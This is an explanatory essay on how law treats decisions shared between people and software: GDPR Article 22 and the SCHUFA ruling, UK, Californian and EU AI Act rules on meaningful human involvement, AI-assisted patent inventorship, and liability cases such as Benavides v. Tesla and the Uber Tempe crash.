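For some products, US law requires evidence about the doctors as well as the software. A federal regulation covers software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images, and it requires the manufacturer to show that the software improves the performance of the people reading those images. FDA guidance from 2022 describes how to design studies that test this. The studies compare doctors using the software with doctors working without it, so a product can pass even if the software alone would do better than doctors using it.

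Defining the team by intended use seems sensible for a regulator. Anyone who uses the software as intended is part of the team, and nobody has to decide whether the software shares the doctor's goals. The definition also covers doctors and software that work badly together, which a results-based definition would not, and the manufacturer has to find out how well the team performs.

The studies are limited because they often use archived scans in which disease is far more common than in a normal clinic, and because the doctors know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers. Doctors may also come to rely on the software more after years of use than they did during the study. The FDA lets manufacturers agree certain software changes with it in advance. Unless the agreed plan includes a new study with doctors, an update could change how doctors respond to the software without anyone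 measuring the change.

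## Laws that ask whether a human or a machine decided

Device regulators can test a doctor and scan software together without working out who contributed what. Companies that make decisions about people often have to work this out, because several privacy rules apply only when a machine decided without real human involvement. These rules don't mention "teaming", but a bank that wants to know whether one of them covers its lending has to determine how much an employee and a program each contributed to each decision, which is hard when they influence each other.

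### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone.

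A company may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. The person can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved. Rijo reports that in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that considers these a trade secret must put that claim to an authority or a court rather than simply refuse to answer.

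European data protection authorities said in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". They thereby rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a company escape Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". They also read the article as a prohibition, which binds companies even if nobody complains. The European Commission has since tried to change this second interpretation, according to Rijo, but the article still had its original wording in October 2026.

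The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a decision split between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sends this score to banks and other customers. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

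The CJEU held that the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and they relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. They also worried that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank could not, since it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling left the German court to check whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

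For human-machine teams, the most interesting part of the ruling is that the judges did not examine how the bank's employees worked. They treated the score itself as the decision, and no human took part in the scoring, so it met the "solely" condition without any argument. If a bank employee nearly always follows the score, that helps to show that the score was decisive, so the employee's involvement doesn't protect SCHUFA.

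It remains unclear how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the score to count as a decision. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as one because the German court found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The court gave no percentage, and its finding concerned only low scores. If a bank refuses everyone with a low score but looks closely at everyone with a high one, the high scores may not be decisions.

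### The British and Californian tests

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new provisions on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates a person, such as credit scoring. Ministers can also make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

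The Act changed the consequences more than the test. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as describing a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Strict limits remain on automated decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. Otherwise, a company may generally automate a significant decision if it tells the person about it, hears their views, provides human intervention on request and lets them contest the result.

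The same Act applies a looser test to the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely" automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore avoid the label even if the official never used that opportunity. Parliament evidently knew how to write a test that a nominal reviewer would pass, but it chose a stricter one for ordinary companies.

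The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), interprets the stricter test. The reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the result. These requirements apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and the company should record what the reviewer did. The guidance is not yet final. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

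The ICO does not count the people who designed the system, because they finished their work before anyone's case came up. This makes the test easier to apply, but it leaves out human contributions such as that of the squadron in the convoy case, which influenced every later label by lowering the drones' threshold. The ICO treats a simple rule as a human decision if a person set it in advance, and gives the example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. A bank's cut-off score falls somewhere in between, since people choose the cut-off but software evaluates the applicant. The ICO's example of a lettings platform that automatically assesses would-be tenants suggests that it would attribute the bank's result to the software.

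California's rules cover "automated decisionmaking technology", which "uses computation to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA approves regulations on automated decisionmaking technology, risk assessments, cybersecurity audits*. The regulations define substantial replacement as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who approves a decision without meeting all three requirements does not count.

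Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), an announcement by the state's privacy agency, the CPPA. They will have to notify people beforehand, give them information about the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, which would have included many advisory tools, but the agency dropped those words. When a commenter asked it to narrow the rules further to cover only fully automated systems, the agency refused, replying in CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* that the underlying statute is not limited to "solely" automated decisions.

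### The AI Act's exemption and its duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, first classifies systems by their purpose. It lists uses that are normally "high-risk", including recruitment, some public benefits and assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. Providers of high-risk systems have duties on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The initial classification doesn't depend on who makes the final decision, so the list also covers software that only advises a recruiter.

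The division between human and machine returns in an exemption. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The Act recognises four kinds of system that can qualify:

- Some perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- Others improve the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by polishing the language of a finished report.
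- A system may also look for patterns or deviations in past decisions, such as a teacher's marks, provided that it does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
- The last kind prepares for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing the files.

The exemption for completed work depends on whether the human or the software works first. If a recruiter writes an assessment and software then corrects the grammar, the human work is already complete when the software starts. The system would probably not qualify if it drafted the assessment and the recruiter corrected it, even if the finished text were identical. The exemption is one of the few places where the law avoids the problem of two-way influence by fixing the order of work, much like the idea of recording a doctor's reading before the software's outlines appear.

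"Preparatory" is harder to define. A program that sorts job applications alphabetically prepares the recruiter's work, but a program that puts the best candidates at the top also prepares it, in the ordinary sense of the word. That ranking would influence which applications a busy recruiter reads at all. The Act covers many such cases with a separate rule that a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. A provider that considers its system exempt must document why before putting the system on the market.

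The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Human review can place a decision outside Article 22, but under the AI Act human oversight is a requirement.

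These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

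### A loan officer who agrees 98 per cent of the time

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from individuals. Software scores each one and recommends approving 800 and refusing 200. A loan officer makes the final decisions and follows the recommendation in 980 cases. The 98 per cent agreement rate alone does not show whether any of the tests is met, because a careful officer and a careless one could both reach it.

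The table compares an officer who studies every file with one who studies the promising files and clicks through the low scores.

| Test | Studies every file | Clicks through low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, applied to the bank's decision | Not solely automated | Solely automated, at least for those refusals |
| Article 22, applied to an outside agency's score (SCHUFA) | Uncertain | The score is probably a decision |
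| UK test for companies | Meaningful involvement | No meaningful involvement in those refusals |
| UK test for intelligence services, for comparison | Not entirely automated | Not entirely automated |
| California | Human involvement | No human involvement in those refusals |
| AI Act | High-risk | High-risk, and oversight is probably inadequate |

For Article 22 and the British test, the bank would have to show what the officer does with each file. An officer who handles 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, which may be enough for a simple loan but not for a self-employed applicant with three years of accounts. It also matters whether the officer sees the payslips or only the score. If the officer must write a justification to depart from the software but not to follow it, the officer has little practical authority to disagree. The ICO has advised in guidance since at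 least 2019 that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation, but it gives no agreement rate at which following becomes routine.

The British test applies to each decision separately, so the same officer can make a human decision and, five minutes later, an automated one. An average of 98 per cent does not show this variation. Applicants with low scores are also the least likely to get a real review, because the officer has little reason to spend time on them.

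Under the SCHUFA ruling, it matters which way the 20 disagreements went. If the officer turned 20 recommended refusals into approvals, a low score led to refusal in 180 of 200 cases, or 90 per cent. If the officer refused 20 people whom the software would have approved, every low score led to refusal. The overall agreement rate is the same either way, but only the second outcome clearly matches the finding the CJEU relied on.

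A careful officer might read the accounts of all 200 low scorers and independently conclude that nearly all of them cannot afford the loan. The refusal figures would look the same as those of an officer who followed the score without reading the accounts, but the bank would not be drawing strongly on the score in any ordinary sense. The CJEU did not have to distinguish agreeing with a score from relying on it, and a later court would have to decide which one counts. To tell the two apart, the court might need to know how officers assess the same files without seeing the score.

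If the bank calculates the score with its own software, it can explain the result, so the gap that worried the CJEU is much smaller. The court's broad concept of a decision might still cover an internal score. But its warning about circumvention concerned a situation involving three parties, and a bank would argue that only the officer's final decision counts.

In California, the first check would be on the officer's knowledge. An officer who has never learned what a score of 612 means does not count as involved, however long he or she spends on the file. The officer could skip irrelevant documents, because the agency has said that reviewers need not analyse "all" information. Many ordinary consumer loans are probably outside the rules, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy statute.

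The outcome is most predictable under the AI Act. Scoring individuals' creditworthiness is on the Act's high-risk list and involves profiling, so the bank's supplier cannot use the exemption even if the officer overrules half the recommendations. The main doubt about classification is whether a very simple scorecard counts as an "AI system". Classification does not settle whether the oversight is good enough. From December 2027 a regulator could treat 98 per cent agreement as a reason to investigate, but the Act specifies no rate that would prove a breach, and an officer should usually agree with an accurate system.

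### The nominal reviewer

Companies in the EU have a financial reason to put a person at the end of an automated process, because the fine for having nobody there can be far larger than the cost of employing someone to approve a list of decisions every morning. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch data protection authority found that, between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and had permanently closed some accounts when the ratings stayed low. Uber has ended the practices and appealed against the fine, which Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, describes as the second-largest under European privacy law.

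Several commenters on California's rules predicted this response. They argued that the narrower definition would exempt any system in which a human had "even glancing involvement", and that businesses had already used the same strategy to avoid New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The CPPA replied that a business cannot "self-certify" its way out of the rules, because the reviewer has to meet the three requirements in practice. Other commenters asked the agency to require explicitly that reviewers have enough time. It declined, saying that the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. That reading is sensible, but an explicit requirement would protect reviewers better.

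The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated hiring, examines such reviews at employers whose tools give each candidate a "fit" score. Most of the employers said that the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers checked the scores and chose the candidates. But the evidence suggested that managers faced with many applications concentrated on the high scorers and often approved the rejection of low scorers without reading their answers. In the ICO's case study, a manager trained to review every score only glances at candidates marked "red" before rejecting them, and the ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. The employers may well have believed what they said, so a large number of applications can make a review nominal even when nobody intends to deceive.

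The ICO lets employers either organise a real review for every candidate or accept that the decision is automated and apply the safeguards. This gives them less reason to use a pretend reviewer, because openly automating the decision is lawful in most British cases and may cost less than reading every application. Employers in the EU have less reason to be candid, since they must also find an exception that permits the automation. Many employers don't hide it. In a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals cited by the ICO, 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

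None of these regulators has solved the problem of proving that a person actually considered a decision. A log can show that an officer had a file open for four minutes, but not whether the officer thought about it. The experiments on automation bias found that even a conscientious reviewer may follow bad advice. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that oversight is meaningful only if the person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. A company can document all three, and regulators would probably do better to demand those records than to set a minimum number of overrides, which a bank could meet by overruling the software at random.

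### Patents and the AI system as a tool

US patent law also depends on what a human contributed, but the patent office has taken a different approach. A patent needs an inventor, and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) a federal appeals court held that only a natural person can be one. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (28 November 2025) calls AI systems "instruments used by human inventors" and compares them to laboratory equipment and research databases. Under the guidance, AI systems may "generate ideas" without becoming co-inventors.

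The guidance replaced a version from February 2024, which had borrowed a test for joint inventors called the Pannu factors. Under that test, each person must contribute significantly to the invention as a whole, so when one person had worked with an AI system, examiners could ask whether the human's part was large enough. The patent office now applies the factors only among humans, when several of them worked on an invention. If one person worked with AI, the examiner asks whether that person conceived the invention, that is, formed a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".

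The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions rest on the same court decisions, and that in the new one the office mainly tells examiners to be more flexible. The new version still seems to be current. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, described it in March as the office's existing position, and no replacement appears to have followed.

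Treating the machine as a tool means that only humans can be named on the patent application and that nobody has to calculate the machine's share of the invention, but the human's contribution must still be identified. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a compound that blocks a certain enzyme, then makes the proposed compound by standard methods. Before reading the answer, the chemist had what the guidance calls "just a general goal or research plan", which is not conception. If a colleague had proposed the compound, the colleague would be the inventor.

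If an AI system took the colleague's place, a court might hold that the chemist conceived the invention on reading and understanding the answer, because the idea was then complete in a human mind for the first time. Or it might hold that nobody conceived the invention, so there would be no inventor and no valid patent. The guidance does not settle which result is correct. A chemist who substantially changed the proposed compound, or who had narrowed the search to a particular structure, would have a stronger claim, but how much stronger depends on the details of the exchange.

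Examiners will rarely look into those details, because the patent office presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. The dispute is more likely to arise years later, when a competitor tries to have the patent declared invalid. The best evidence would be the record of the chemist's prompts and the system's outputs, if the employer has kept it.

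## Who is liable when a human-machine team causes harm

When a human-machine team injures someone, a court may have to decide who pays and sometimes who goes to prison. Courts cannot fine or imprison the machine, so they must attribute its part in the harm to people and companies or leave the victim to bear the loss. The US patent office, by contrast, can disregard a machine's share of an invention because that share has injured nobody.

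### What courts have to establish

Criminal liability usually requires prohibited conduct and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), such as intending to kill or consciously disregarding a serious risk. The prosecutor must prove both beyond reasonable doubt. Walker-Munro and Assaad note that some "strict" offences need no guilty mind, but legislators mostly reserve these for minor or regulatory matters.

Civil liability is mainly about compensation. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that, more likely than not, the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, fell short of it and thereby caused the harm. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents, explains that much depends on what the defendant could have foreseen. Intention matters less than in criminal law, though a court may add punitive damages for especially bad conduct.

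In product liability, unlike negligence, the victim of a defective product does not always have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Florida juries must judge the design by the technology available when the company made the product.

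The claimant must also prove causation, and several people can each be a cause of the same harm. Walker-Munro and Assaad quote an English judgment about a person who incites three others to break into a house. A criminal court would punish each of the four separately, but in a civil claim each can be liable for all the damage. Florida juries instead divide fault into percentages, and a defendant generally pays only its own share. An employer usually has to pay for harm its employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

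### Three conditions for blame

Walker-Munro and Assaad take their account of blame from the philosopher Andreas Matthias and the legal and computing scholars Giovanni Sartor and Andrea Omicini. On this account, it is fair to blame a person only if they knew the relevant facts, had a suitable alternative and were free to choose it. A machine can make each of these conditions harder to meet.

Walker-Munro and Assaad imagine a machine that only supplies information. Its program fails, and the person using it acts on the wrong information. The person has a weak excuse if the error is obvious, since a pilot whose display shows an altitude of minus 4,000 metres has good reason to distrust it. Plausible errors, like the hacked robot's false warnings in the foot-patrol case, are more dangerous. But liability for negligence depends on what a person should have known as well as what they knew, so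 a user who could easily have checked the information may still be liable.

Walker-Munro and Assaad treat the suitability of an alternative as partly subjective and partly objective. Suppose a ship's navigation software shows two routes around a storm and omits a third, safer one because a chart is out of date. The captain picks the better of the two and the ship runs aground. Under Walker-Munro and Assaad's approach, a court would consider what the captain thought possible and what a competent captain would have looked for. They add that choosing the lesser of two evils does not always excuse someone, because it may still violate another person's rights.

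People can lose their freedom of choice in an emergency, or when they are so closely combined with a machine that neither acts separately. Walker-Munro and Assaad expect people to have less freedom in a combat zone than in an office. The pilots of the Lion Air flight had very little freedom, and loan officers who have to justify their decisions only when they depart from the software have less than it appears.

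Walker-Munro and Assaad propose weighing the three conditions to assess how far a human-machine team might be liable. This is a useful way to judge the human member, but the team itself cannot pay damages or be convicted. Whether or not the conditions excuse the human, a designer, manufacturer or employer who failed in a duty may also be liable.

### Practical obstacles

Even when the conditions for blame are agreed, investigators may struggle to identify who made the decision. Walker-Munro and Assaad ask whether a person really decides if the machine presents the situation in a way that leaves only one reasonable option. A civil court can often avoid this question by asking whether the person acted reasonably on the information available. A criminal court has more difficulty because it must establish what the person believed and intended.

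The relevant evidence may also be secret, because companies protect their software as trade secrets and armed forces classify theirs. Even if a court obtains the code, judges and jurors may be unable to tell from it why the machine produced a particular output. Interface adds the "many hands" problem, in which one company may collect the data, another train the model and a third build the interface, so the victim may not know whom to sue. It warns that the companies that use a system often carry too much of the legal burden, because they have less bargaining power than its developers when negotiating contracts.

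Legal systems also differ on when an action counts as involuntary. Walker-Munro and Assaad leave open whether a machine could "impair" its human partner in the sense that some defences require.

The last obstacle is finding a fitting remedy. Punishing a machine has no obvious benefit, and punishing a person who had no conscious control over the machine seems unjust. Compensation is easier to arrange, because a manufacturer or employer can pay the victim even if no one deserves punishment.

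### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn from experience can leave nobody fairly responsible for what they do, because manufacturers cannot predict how the machines will behave after learning and users cannot control them well enough. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap. Walker-Munro and Assaad quote him on the "injustice of holding men responsible" for machines they could not sufficiently control.

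The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors, but Elish argued that automation had also left them with little practice for the situation they suddenly faced when the autopilot disconnected.

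The problem Matthias describes, in which nobody deserves the blame, can occur in the same case as the one Elish describes, in which someone gets too much of it. An investigator who finds nobody clearly at fault may blame whoever held the controls.

The usual argument is that existing law can already hold designers and organisations liable. A company that releases a machine knowing that it will behave unpredictably may be negligent, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular error. Product liability can apply without proof of carelessness, and employers answer for their staff. This argument is stronger for compensation than for punishment, because criminal courts generally need to find that someone in the company had a guilty mind, and each person in a long chain of design decisions may have known only a small part of the risk.

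It also doesn't fully answer Elish. A jury that can assign fault to a manufacturer might still assign too much to the driver.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida. He was using Autopilot, which steers the car within its lane and controls its speed but requires the driver to pay attention throughout. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that McGee dropped his phone during a call and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at about 60 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

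Autopilot's cruise control was set to the speed limit of 45 miles per hour, according to CleanTechnica (2025), but McGee had pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62. Both sides accepted this but disagreed about how it affected the rest of the system.

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued both McGee and Tesla. McGee settled, and the case against Tesla went to trial. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, 2025). The plaintiffs could still argue that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings and that Autopilot's design was defective in three respects.

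Their first complaint about the design was that drivers could activate Autopilot on roads it was not meant for. Tesla's instructions told drivers to use it only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, but the car did not enforce this limit.

The plaintiffs also argued that the car did too little to keep drivers attentive. If a driver ignored its warnings, Autopilot switched off, which Tesla called a "strikeout", but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the journey that ended in the crash. One of their experts testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

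According to Quimbee's summary of the case, the last design complaint was that Autopilot did not warn McGee or brake when it detected obstacles, including a pedestrian.

In a motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. Tesla concluded that in the final moments "McGee was driving the car; the car wasn't driving itself." He had passed the stop sign dozens of times, always having to brake for it himself, and admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching the road.

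Tesla also defended the design, writing that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 but only one, a Cadillac with a hands-free system, restricted it to mapped roads, and only four cars used a camera to monitor the driver. Tesla's car had detected the Tahoe and correctly identified it as outside the lane, but the detection software was running in "shadow mode", collecting data for future features, and could not brake or steer. Tesla argued that cars that braked for objects outside their lane would also brake for dangers that weren't there and cause other crashes.

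Tesla's motion describes the driver's partnership with Autopilot in two different ways. It defends the decision not to restrict Autopilot to certain roads by saying that the system let the driver "work in tandem with it" as weather and traffic changed, but it explains the crash by treating the driver as acting alone. The two descriptions can be reconciled, since a driver can leave the partnership by overriding the machine. But Tesla's argument about the override concerns the cruise control, and a driver who trusts a car to hold its lane may be readier to look for a phone on the floor. The plaintiffs had to show only that a defect in Autopilot contributed to what McGee did, not that Autopilot was "driving".

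In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total.

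Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. It argued, among other things, that McGee's share of the fault should have been much closer to 100 per cent, and that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending after those filings.

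McGee met all three conditions for blame, since he knew about the stop sign, could have braked and was free to do so. The jury still assigned a third of the fault to Tesla, because a manufacturer's responsibility for a design does not depend on whether the user had an excuse. The case also did not involve the kind of responsibility gap that Matthias described. The plaintiffs criticized which roads the system was allowed to operate on, the length of the lockout and the limits on braking, all of which engineers had chosen.

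The description of the arrangement mattered for some of the questions in the case but not for others.

| Question | Did the description matter? |
|---|---|
| What would an ordinary buyer expect the car to do? | Yes: the plaintiffs argued that the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's publicity promised too much |
| Did Tesla deserve punitive damages? | Partly: the plaintiffs relied on Tesla's public statements, but also on its response to earlier crashes |
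| Who was driving in the last seconds? | Partly: car data showed what McGee did, but not whether "overriding" one function ended Autopilot's contribution |
| Would a longer lockout or a restriction on roads have prevented the crash? | No: this depends on how McGee would have behaved |
| How large were the victims' losses? | No |

The publicity included a 2016 video with the message "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Tesla replied that McGee had never heard or read Elon Musk's statements about the cars. This is a good reply to a claim that the statements misled McGee, but a weaker one under the consumer-expectations test, which concerns ordinary buyers. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, also identifies Tesla's public statements as one of the two main issues at trial.

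The word "override" can be just as influential. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators used it about a driver in Texas who pressed the accelerator all the way down and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver did override the speed control, but that does not establish whether a better design would have responded differently.

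The result would probably have been very different if McGee had been the person injured. A law professor notes in Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. Under the shared-fault rules of most US states, a driver who was 67 per cent responsible would have recovered nothing, even with the same car design and division of control.

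### The Uber safety driver

In March 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to monitor the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and so failed to predict her path. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's software was in control. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

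Vasquez had been looking down at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against the complacency that comes with monitoring automation. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

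Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's theory fits the criminal side of this case quite well, because Vasquez had the least influence over the software, the staffing and the braking delay, yet was the only one prosecuted. But "barely controlled" would be an exaggeration, because she had a brake pedal and her job was to watch the road. Her conduct would have been careless whether the law called her a driver, a supervisor or a teammate. The Florida jury could hold McGee mostly responsible and still make Tesla pay for its share, but a criminal court could not divide a conviction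 between Vasquez and Uber.

The label might have mattered more if the case had gone to trial. Her lawyers could have argued that a person who only monitors a car should not be held to the standard of a driver. The court would still have had to decide how a reasonable monitor behaves, and it probably would not have accepted watching television on a phone.

### How people divide the blame

Few of these cases reach a jury, so experiments are the main evidence on how ordinary people divide blame between human and machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described fatal crashes to participants. Each car had two drivers, one with primary control and one who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants put more blame on the driver who made a mistake, whether human or machine, but when both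 made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human. The jury in *Benavides* also assigned the smaller share of blame to the manufacturer, though a single verdict is weak evidence of how juries generally decide.

This is consistent with the four studies described earlier, in which people assigned more responsibility to someone whose partner was an AI. Like those studies, the crash experiment had no independent measure of deserved blame, so it cannot show that the human became a crumple zone.

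Experiments show that doctors can reduce their blame for harm by following a machine's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. But the doctor gained no similar protection by rejecting advice to give an unusual dose and giving the standard one instead.

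A more recent experiment comes closer to a malpractice trial. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked US adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or lung cancer (682). The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about an AI system that had examined the same scan. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

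| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and only 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When an AI system found what the radiologist had missed, the share of participants siding with the patient rose by 17 percentage points in one case and 13 in the other. The share fell by six and two points when the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, and neither fall was statistically significant. The software could therefore hurt the radiologist's defence more than it helps. A radiologist who worries about being sued has a reason to follow an alert even against their own judgement, which would encourage automation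 bias.

In the brain-bleed case, the share of participants siding with the patient fell by 24 percentage points once they knew that half of the AI's alerts were false. In the lung-cancer case, information about error rates lowered that share by only about six points, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the facts. These mock jurors read short summaries and decided without hearing witnesses or discussing the case. They also judged only the radiologist, so the experiment does not show how they would have divided fault between the radiologist and the software company.

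### Which problems a definition could solve

A clearer definition would help most where liability depends on a category, as it does in two UK laws on automated vehicles. As Interface describes them, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in charge from criminal liability for how the car drives in self-driving mode and moves responsibility to the company behind the system. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers civil claims, under which insurers can pay victims first and recover the money from the company afterwards. Under rules like these, who is liable could depend on where an unclear boundary between assisting a driver and replacing one is drawn. Even with a clearer definition, lawyers would still argue about handovers, such as whether the person had regained control two seconds before a crash.

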